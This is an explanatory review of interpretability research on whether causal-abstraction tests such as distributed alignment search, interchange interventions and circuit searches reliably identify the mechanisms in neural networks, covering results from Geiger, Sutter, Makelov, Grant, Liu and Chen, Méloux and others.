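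These scores are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same interventions they used to train the rotation. This reuse probably matters little here, because a 16-by-16 rotation has only 120 adjustable quantities and they trained it on 640,000 examples, though it would normally be a serious weakness. A low score is less reliable than a high one. For the first comparison in layer 3, the best group of neurons scored 57%, while DAS scored 50% at every setting tried. Selecting neurons is a special case of choosing a rotation, so gradient descent may have missed a slightly better solution.

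As in the addition task, coordinates that held x₁ and x₂ separately could also get a perfect score. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for the first comparison, looking for the identity of x₁. It scored 51%, so the network seems to have discarded the objects and kept only whether they match.

The same check changed the conclusion of their other experiment. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found coordinates in layer 9 that matched the relation between the two words with an IIA of 100%. But within those coordinates, the second rotation found the identity of an individual word with an IIA of 97–98%. The coordinates therefore held the two words, from which the rest of the network could still work out the relation.

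### The assumption that variables are linear

DAS can find a variable only if the network stores it along fixed directions. The claim that networks generally do this is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is weaker than assuming that each variable has its own neurons, but it still rules out many ways of storing information, such as storing a number in the length of a vector and something else in its direction.

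*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives evidence for and against the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have found linear representations of many things in language models, including sentiment, facts, grammar and the truth of statements. Such representations are also plausible because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. The evidence against the hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's length. Those networks are much simpler than language models, and in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. However, most of the searches had assumed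 linearity, so they could hardly have found one.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. A researcher who suspects that a variable is stored nonlinearly could replace the rotation with any invertible function, including one computed by a second neural network. The researcher would still transform the activations, swap some coordinates and transform back.

### Any algorithm fits any network

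Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test meaningless. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. **The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.** This holds for texts and digital images.
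2. **Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, ignoring the limited precision of computers.
3. **In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.** Language models can violate this in theory but rarely seem to in practice.
4. **The network is large enough.** It must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
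5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

None of these concerns how the network computes its answers, so the theorem applies whether the network follows the algorithm or works in a completely different way.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. Suppose it always gives the right sum, and a researcher wants to show that it first computes S = a + b. The map can turn each pattern of activations into two coordinates, each a number that encodes the entire input. Such codes exist because there are more real numbers than inputs. The first coordinate then "contains" S and every other variable, because anyone who knows the whole input can work them out.

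If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 6, 9), then after the swap the first coordinate is the code for (4, 6, 9) and the second is the code for (1, 2, 3). This combination never occurs in a normal run, so we can still choose which activations the map turns it back into. From the two codes, we can work out that the algorithm predicts (4 + 6) + 3 = 13. By the third assumption, some pattern of activations makes the network output 13, so we can have the map send the combination there. Infinitely many patterns produce that output, so we can give every combination a different one and keep the map invertible.

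The same network would also pass with an algorithm that first adds b and c. For the same swap, this algorithm predicts 1 + (6 + 9) = 16, and a different map sends the combination to activations that produce 16. In both cases the map does the addition, and the network only outputs the result. When nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network's ordinary answers don't change.

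A rotation can't be adjusted separately for each combination of inputs, because its formula determines the result of every swap. The theorem therefore doesn't cover linear maps, though they can still pass the test for the wrong reasons in other ways.

### Maps that work on untrained networks

The map in the proof is a lookup table too large to build. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether more ordinary maps can also succeed where they shouldn't. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, whose power they could vary by adding layers or widening them. They measured IIA on interventions not used in training.

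On the hierarchical equality task, scores with rotations again fell sharply by the third layer. With a non-linear map, both comparisons scored close to 100% in every layer. A researcher using only rotations would conclude that the comparisons are in layer 1, while one using only non-linear maps could not tell where they are.

They then tried networks with random weights, which answer at chance. In the best of five runs, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% for the two comparisons, about three-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score. The network had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied whatever looked like the algorithm.

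The results are more striking for the IOI task, where the algorithm's one variable is whether the name in the second sentence is the first or the second of the two names introduced earlier. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", Kristi is the second name, so the algorithm answers "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task.

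With random weights, all four models reached near-perfect IIA when the map was non-linear. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, even before the first step. Rotations scored much lower early on and came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

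These experiments go further than the theorem, because they include untrained networks, which don't satisfy its fifth assumption. But in the trained equality network, no map scored much above 50% for the identity of x₁, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. The non-linear map scored over 99% on its own training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but at most 55% when there were 1.28 million. This suggests that it could memorise a small set but was not powerful enough to represent the function in the proof.

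### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. However, memorising individual examples can't fully explain their experimental results, because the maps for untrained models also worked on new sentences.

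Those new sentences used names from the training sentences. When the two sets had no names in common, the maps for the untrained Pythia-410M failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned which activations make it output each name, but that doesn't help with names that weren't in the training sentences. Even with a powerful map, the harder test distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

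The map may not have found the algorithm in the trained model. A trained model has to represent which names occurred and where. A powerful map could use this information to work out the pattern of names itself, then choose activations that give the right answer. This would work for new names as well, so generalisation rules out a map that relies on familiar examples but not one that does part of the computation.

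Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the question of whether a network implements an algorithm has no answer until someone specifies which maps are admissible. On this view, the theorem shows what follows from admitting every map, and so gives a reason to admit fewer. They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and that researchers should judge it by how well it supports generalisation and prediction.

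They also point out that choosing a map means choosing which interventions count as evidence. A circuit for the equality task might have one component that checks whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit stores the result for the second pair, but a map can recover it by comparing the two components' outputs, which agree when the second pair matches. Under this map, the circuit passes as an implementation of the algorithm that checks both pairs.

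To change only the result for the first pair, however, the experimenter must fix the first component and also, in effect, rewire the circuit so that the second component no longer depends on the first pair, only on the second pair and the new value. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say that the original circuit implements the algorithm, given that such operations may seem complex and unnatural. A researcher who looked only at the IIA would not notice the rewiring.

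Researchers usually respond by restricting the maps to rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, but the restriction needs a justification. If they justify it by saying that networks store variables linearly, they can't also use the success of rotations as their main evidence for that claim. Sutter and colleagues note that rotations tracked the Pythia model's performance much more closely than non-linear maps did. They find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Researchers who used probing classifiers had the same debate about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

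### Checks for a learned map

DAS trains the map to maximise agreement with the algorithm, so a high training score is weak evidence for the explanation unless the map is very simple. The researcher should hold out whatever the explanation is supposed to generalise to. For the IOI task, the test should use new names and preferably new sentence templates, because the untrained models can pass on new sentences that reuse old names.

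It also helps to compare IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy. If a network gets 60% of questions right but scores 95% on swaps between different inputs, the map is probably supplying some of the right answers. Sutter's team found that IIA exceeded the model's accuracy in some cases even when the map was a rotation.

The most direct control is to repeat the procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the map, the training data and the number of training steps the same. Suppose chance is 50% and the trained network scores 95%. If the random network scored 52%, that would suggest that the map depends on something the trained network learned. If it scored 90%, the trained network's score would be almost no evidence of this.

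This control matters for rotations too. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the equality task and found that IIA was no better than chance when the layers were small. It rose once the layers had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a wide layer contains so many random directions that some of them happen to work. Modern language models have wide layers, so a researcher can't assume that a rotation is too limited to reach a high IIA using such directions.

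A version of the model from before it learned the task, if available, makes a harder control, because it already represents words and positions but can't yet combine them. Testing a different algorithm on the same network also helps. In the equality experiment, the low score for the identity of x₁ shows that DAS didn't give every hypothesis a high score. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammar, uses a related control, taken from work on probes, to measure how much a method can achieve by memorising.

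Researchers should start with the simplest map, single neurons, then try a rotation with few coordinates, then one with more, and report the score at each step. In the first layer of the equality network, one coordinate per comparison gave 88%, two gave 97% and eight gave 100%, so most of the result doesn't depend on a large search. If only a non-linear map succeeds, and it also passes on new inputs and fails on random networks, researchers have good evidence that the activations contain the information needed to compute the variable, but they still don't know whether the network or the map computes it.

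## Right answers through the wrong pathway

A rotation is too simple to carry out the algorithm itself, but it can still make a false hypothesis pass. An interchange intervention may put the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. If the network then produces the predicted output through a pathway it doesn't normally use, the intervention counts as a success, and the IIA rises just as if the researcher had found the normal pathway.

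### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how this happens. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit would change the output if it took any value other than 0, but it is always 0, so the network outputs x.

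Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, hoping to change the output to 5. One way is to patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. The activation's value along this direction is 5/√2 in the source and 1/√2 in the base, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

to the base activation (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

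| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching only the direction between the two units has exactly the intended effect on the output, even though patching both units completely has no effect. The two inputs differ along that direction only because the first unit's value differs, but the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

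Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant. A patch along a direction works only if the activation along it differs between the two inputs and changing that activation changes the output. Here the difference between inputs comes from the first unit and the effect on the output comes from the second. Testing on new inputs wouldn't expose the problem, because patching from any x′ into any x gives activations of ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and an output of x′. The IIA is therefore 100%, the same as for the third unit.

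### Name positions in GPT-2

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov's group used DAS to look for a single direction that holds the position, first in the activations of this MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and then in the residual stream just after the MLP.

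They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch makes the model choose the wrong name. They measured the share of the logit difference between the two names that the patch removed. The model prefers the wrong name only when this share exceeds 100%, so at 50% it still prefers the right one.

| What they patched | Logit difference lost | Predictions flipped |
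|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden neurons have no effect on anything later. The set of such directions is called the null space. If the part of the learned direction that lies in the null space were idle, removing it should make no difference, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly better at the task. The direction behaves much like the one in the three-unit network.

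In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect barely depended on the disconnected part, which Makelov and colleagues defined as whatever the name movers' queries ignore. They also found that, of the components that write to this direction, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts depending on the order of the names. With the same training procedure, DAS had therefore found the position signal in the residual stream and a misleading direction elsewhere.

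Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add a test using an MLP with random weights in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They trained a direction on this MLP's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original patch had. A random MLP hasn't learned anything about names, so the effect depends on the layer's position in the network.

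Makelov and colleagues suspect that MLPs often contain directions that, when patched, give the right answer through the wrong pathway. Such a direction requires two conditions. First, the MLP's hidden neurons must carry the signal, which they usually do because any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream also receives what they send. Second, the MLP must be able to write to the direction that the later component reads, and it can do so even if it normally doesn't. The paper presents this as an informal argument, not a proof, and recommends searching for directions in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch.

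### Facts and edits

The same group looked for misleading directions in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained one direction per pair to swap the answers. Patching these directions in an MLP often changed the model's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

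They also proved that each of these patches has an equivalent edit to the MLP's output weights. The edit has the same form as ROME's and makes the MLP produce the same output at the patched token as the patch does. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This is a possible mechanism for Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME edits succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little effect.

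### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how networks actually distribute information. They were answering the 2023 version of Makelov et al.'s paper, and Geiger also co-wrote its 2024 conference version.

The three-unit network shows why they object. If we replace the first two units, h₁ and h₂, with their sum and difference, the output becomes

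(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

The network now seems to copy its input by two routes, with another term cancelling one of them, so its output is x − x + x = x. Patching along the supposedly false direction changes the first x to x′, and the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. Under this description, the patch changes one of two signals that normally cancel, rather than creating a new route.

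Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in this small network depend on the choice of coordinates. But in a transformer, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel so neatly.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a genuine direction can overlap with the null space, because natural activations vary in many directions, which can include some that later weights ignore. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it lies in the null space.

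Their numerical example is less convincing. The part of the third unit's direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shortened vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the true direction. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but with the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output is 5 and the true direction passes. The misleading direction also passes because its part outside the null space is the same, so the null-space test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output.

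The two groups also read the IOI results differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar scores, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They take the 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the original questions correctly. They also point out that a patch can halve the logit difference while hardly changing the model's behaviour, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

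Makelov's group had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' results support this. When they trained a direction separately in each attention head of layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads known to pass on the position. So an IIA near zero is poor evidence that a component carries no signal.

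The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, and the only algorithm it had to match was "give the source's answer". Gradient descent can probably find many directions that do this for one pair but would be unlikely to work for other facts. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would have been a fairer test of DAS.

Both groups agree that GPT-2's layer 8 MLP contributes little to the position signal in a normal run. The patch is evidence that changing the learned direction weakens the model's preference for the right name, but not that the model normally sends the position through this MLP.

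### How patched states drift from natural ones

The three-unit network never reaches (3, 2, 1) by itself, but it also never reaches (1, 0, 5), the state produced by patching the correct unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that ordinary patching almost unavoidably produces states that a network doesn't reach by itself.

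Suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius r around a central point. One input gives an activation at the circle's right edge, (r, 0), and another gives one at the top, (0, r). Patching the first coordinate from one into the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will leave almost any region. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, because it contains every combination of the values found inside it.

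Grant and colleagues found the same drift in real models. They compared natural and altered activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

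They call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. For example, changing the first unit in the small network never affects the output. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer, or if it changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't reveal. The same divergence can belong in both categories. If it alters an intermediate layer but not the final answer, it is harmless to a claim about the answer but not to one about that layer.

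Distrusting patched activations that lie far from natural ones may not guard against this problem, as the small network shows. Its natural states form the line (x, 0, x). The state that uses the dormant unit, (3, 2, 1), is √6 ≈ 2.4 from the nearest point on that line. Patching the correct unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is farther from the line, at √8 ≈ 2.8, even though this patch succeeds for the right reason.

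Grant and colleagues propose training the alignment map with an extra penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced divergence without lowering intervention accuracy. A version that penalises only divergence along the directions assigned to variables also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. But the penalty, which they describe as a first step, doesn't distinguish pernicious from harmless divergence.

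### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows the true mechanism in most language models, so it is hard to check whether an intervention succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the models on subject-verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

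Each pathway consists of 24 units, and a unit turns on only when the activations go further in some direction than on any test prompt. The pathways therefore stay off in normal runs and don't change the model's answers. If an intervention turns them on, they push the output towards one answer or another. To test whether a success was false, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped.

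They built four kinds of pathway. Three of them push at least some neurons outside their usual range, so a test of individual neurons can detect them. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination of values is unusual. The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions in total.

Liu and Chen compared two ways of detecting false successes. The first measures how far the patched activation is from natural ones. The second, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens later in the network. It repeats the patched run but forces every later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. The score is

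HPC = (logit difference − logit difference with neurons restricted) / typical logit difference

or zero if this is negative. Both logit differences favour the answer that the patched model gave. If the restriction lowers the difference from 4 to 1 and the typical value is 3, HPC is 1, so most of the decision depended on neurons behaving unnaturally.

The table shows how well each detector separated false successes from genuine ones on the gender task. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

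| Model | Distance to nearest natural activation, visible pathways | HPC, visible pathways | HPC with projection, pathways within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.48 |

Across all the pathways, two distance measures did worse than guessing on the gender task, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on the other task. False successes on the gender task tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, as in the three-unit network.

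HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for visible pathways on both tasks. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is close to a best case, because these pathways produce exactly the kind of activity that HPC suppresses. When every neuron stayed within its range, the scores for the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the later activations to a nearby natural combination before restricting them (the projection in the last column) helped in some cases but left the score at chance for Qwen on the gender task. A low HPC therefore can't rule out that an intervention worked through the wrong pathway.

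Optimisation made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task got more than half of their logit difference from those pathways. They then tested a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most. This version still succeeded in some cases, mostly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes that relied on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but the restricted version still produced false successes.

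A planted pathway shows that DAS will use a hidden route if one is available, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have such routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. When Liu and Chen patched the last token in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons. These successes may be false, but nobody can tell without knowing which route is genuine in the unmodified model. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring about pathways this check can detect, but they provide little evidence about pathways that keep neurons within their natural ranges. No other group has replicated the study, so the Qwen result in particular needs confirmation.

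### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alignment map can produce a false success without a dormant direction, by combining two directions that the model uses for different purposes. One separates the inputs into groups, and the other steers the output. Together they can imitate a variable that the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues had earlier proved that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to any network.

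Their main example is a rule that no competent model of English should follow: use "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. Suppose a language model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A neuron is then added that records the subject's gender, as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model's answers stay exactly the same. A map can still link the neuron to the verb direction, so that patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" changes "is" to "are".

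The choice of map affects how easily this works. Let d be the gender coordinate and s the verb coordinate, where a negative s gives "is" and a positive s gives "are". Both sentences have singular subjects, so suppose s is −3 in each. Patching along the direction halfway between d and s raises s by only 1, to −2, so the verb stays singular. A more flexible linear map can use s − 3d as its second coordinate instead of s. In the sentence about the man, d is −1, so this coordinate is 0. If the researcher changes d to 1 and holds the second coordinate at 0, s becomes 3 and the model outputs "are".

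Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make this connection if the model has both directions and the input groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within them. A similar result holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. The two directions don't need to be related in the model's normal computation.

One test of this used a map that rotates the activations and then applies a general linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number, so the success is mainly a warning about the method.

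The second task is harder to dismiss, because the MIB benchmark had treated its variable as plausible. When adding 27 and 64, an algorithm might store a "carry" to record that 7 + 4 exceeds 9. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry, so patching that value into the first sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of such sums. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find the carry in the model, but the more flexible map succeeded.

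Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. The two directions matched when they tested the grammatical number of the subject, a feature that the model does use. The researchers could also use the same carry distinction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the connection between the carry and the answer came from the map.

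Removing the two-dimensional plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to only 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The model therefore barely depends on the plane for addition, although removing it hurt accuracy slightly more than removing random planes did, and other components might have compensated for the loss.

Parasite features may also be harder to detect than dormant directions. The verb direction is active whenever the model chooses between "is" and "are", so a patch can produce a state that occurs naturally for other sentences. A test that looks for neurons outside their usual ranges could easily miss such a patch. Examining the plane, as Sutter and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence about whether a map has joined two unrelated directions. But it can't show that Llama has no carry variable, because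 the model might store one in a form that a linear map can't isolate.

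## Whether the tests single out one explanation

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test even without a hidden pathway or an overly flexible map. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the term in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to ask whether only one explanation of a given network behaviour can pass a given test.

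### Networks small enough to search exhaustively

They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways. First, they started from the network, ran each possible circuit on its own, kept those that made no errors, and listed the logic gates that each neuron's activations could represent. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps with an IIA of 100%. The table gives the results for one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

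| What they looked for | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that make no errors | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms with a perfect alignment | Both of the two they tried |
| Perfect alignments of those two algorithms | 159 |

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading.

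### One circuit, two readings

In another XOR network, one circuit has 24 readings. Its first-layer neurons are labelled P and Q, and its second-layer neurons are labelled R and S. One reading is as follows.

| Inputs | P: not both inputs on | Q: neither input on | R: P off or Q on | S: P or Q on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
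| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron might turn on whenever R is off, which would make S irrelevant. Or it might turn on only when R is off and S is on. Both rules fit all four rows, because S is always on when R is off.

An interchange intervention could distinguish the two rules. If a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in S from (1, 1), both R and S are off, a combination that no input produces. The first rule predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0. The search for readings included no such interventions, so it counted both.

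Other readings differ in where they put the boundary between "off" and "on". The boundaries that Méloux and colleagues report imply that P's activation falls in steps as more inputs turn on. Depending on the boundary, P means "not both" or "neither". A variable that counted the inputs that are on would describe P better than either reading, but the search allowed only two values.

The search that used interventions found 12 perfect alignments of four formulas in this network. The formulas form two pairs that differ only in their labels. For example, "at least one input is on, and not both" is a rewording of "it is not true that both are on or neither is". Without the duplicates, six alignments of two algorithms remain, and one algorithm just repeats a step of the other. The large totals therefore overstate how many explanations conflict, though some do.

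A wrong circuit can also pass these tests easily, because a function of two binary inputs has only four cases and only 16 such functions exist. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

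### Circuits that barely overlap in GPT-2

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit in GPT-2 small and then searched for another that was as different from it as possible. Their search uses gradient descent to choose edges. It favors small, accurate circuits whose removal breaks the task, and it penalizes reusing edges from the first circuit. They set all edges outside the circuit to zero, which is usually a harsher test than replacing them with activations from another prompt.

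Two circuits found for the IOI task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. The circuits overlapped more in their attention heads and MLPs than in their edges, so they differed mainly in how these components were connected.

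This doesn't mean the model contains two independent copies of the mechanism. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it when the first is missing.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. This count exaggerates the disagreement, since an edge with an 80% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 1.2% chance of appearing in all 20. More importantly, a circuit with only those 11 edges gave the right answer over 90% of the time, so the circuits seem to share a small core.

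Three of the 11 edges reach 86.7% by themselves. They form a path from the input through the first MLP to the value of head 10.7, and then to the output. In the intact model, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name. The three-edge circuit has no edge that controls where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly. The repeated name would then count twice, and because the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it would lower that name's score the most. If so, the smallest circuit gets the right answer by a different mechanism from the intact model's.

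Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They found accurate circuits only after separating the sentences in which the right name comes first from those in which it comes second. But a circuit for one of these groups could succeed by always picking the first name, or always the second, without detecting the repetition, so these circuits are weak evidence that no part of the model is essential to the original task.

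### Why different circuits can give the same answers

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which rests on counting:

1. Assume that each part of the network adds a fixed amount to the outputs on each test prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its parts' effects.
2. Divide the range of possible outputs into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and give nearly the same outputs.
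3. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given circuit. If a cell contains more than that, two of its circuits must overlap little.
4. If the outputs of both are close enough to the full model's, they also give the same answers as the model.

The last step requires the circuits to be close to the model. Chen and colleagues have to assume this because the counting doesn't establish it. Two circuits can share a cell because they are wrong in the same way.

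The argument also guarantees little when there are many test prompts. The proof treats GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs as the parts, which gives fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. With 47 prompts and ten distinguishable output levels for each, there are 10⁴⁷ combinations of output levels, so no two circuits have to share one. Counting individual edges gives many more circuits, but each extra prompt still multiplies the number of combinations. Low-overlap circuits may still exist, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

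### Every subset of a neuron group

When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether removing another group would have the same effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this with his own groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The questions required two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's uncle. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Replacing the activations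 of 12 random neurons never did.

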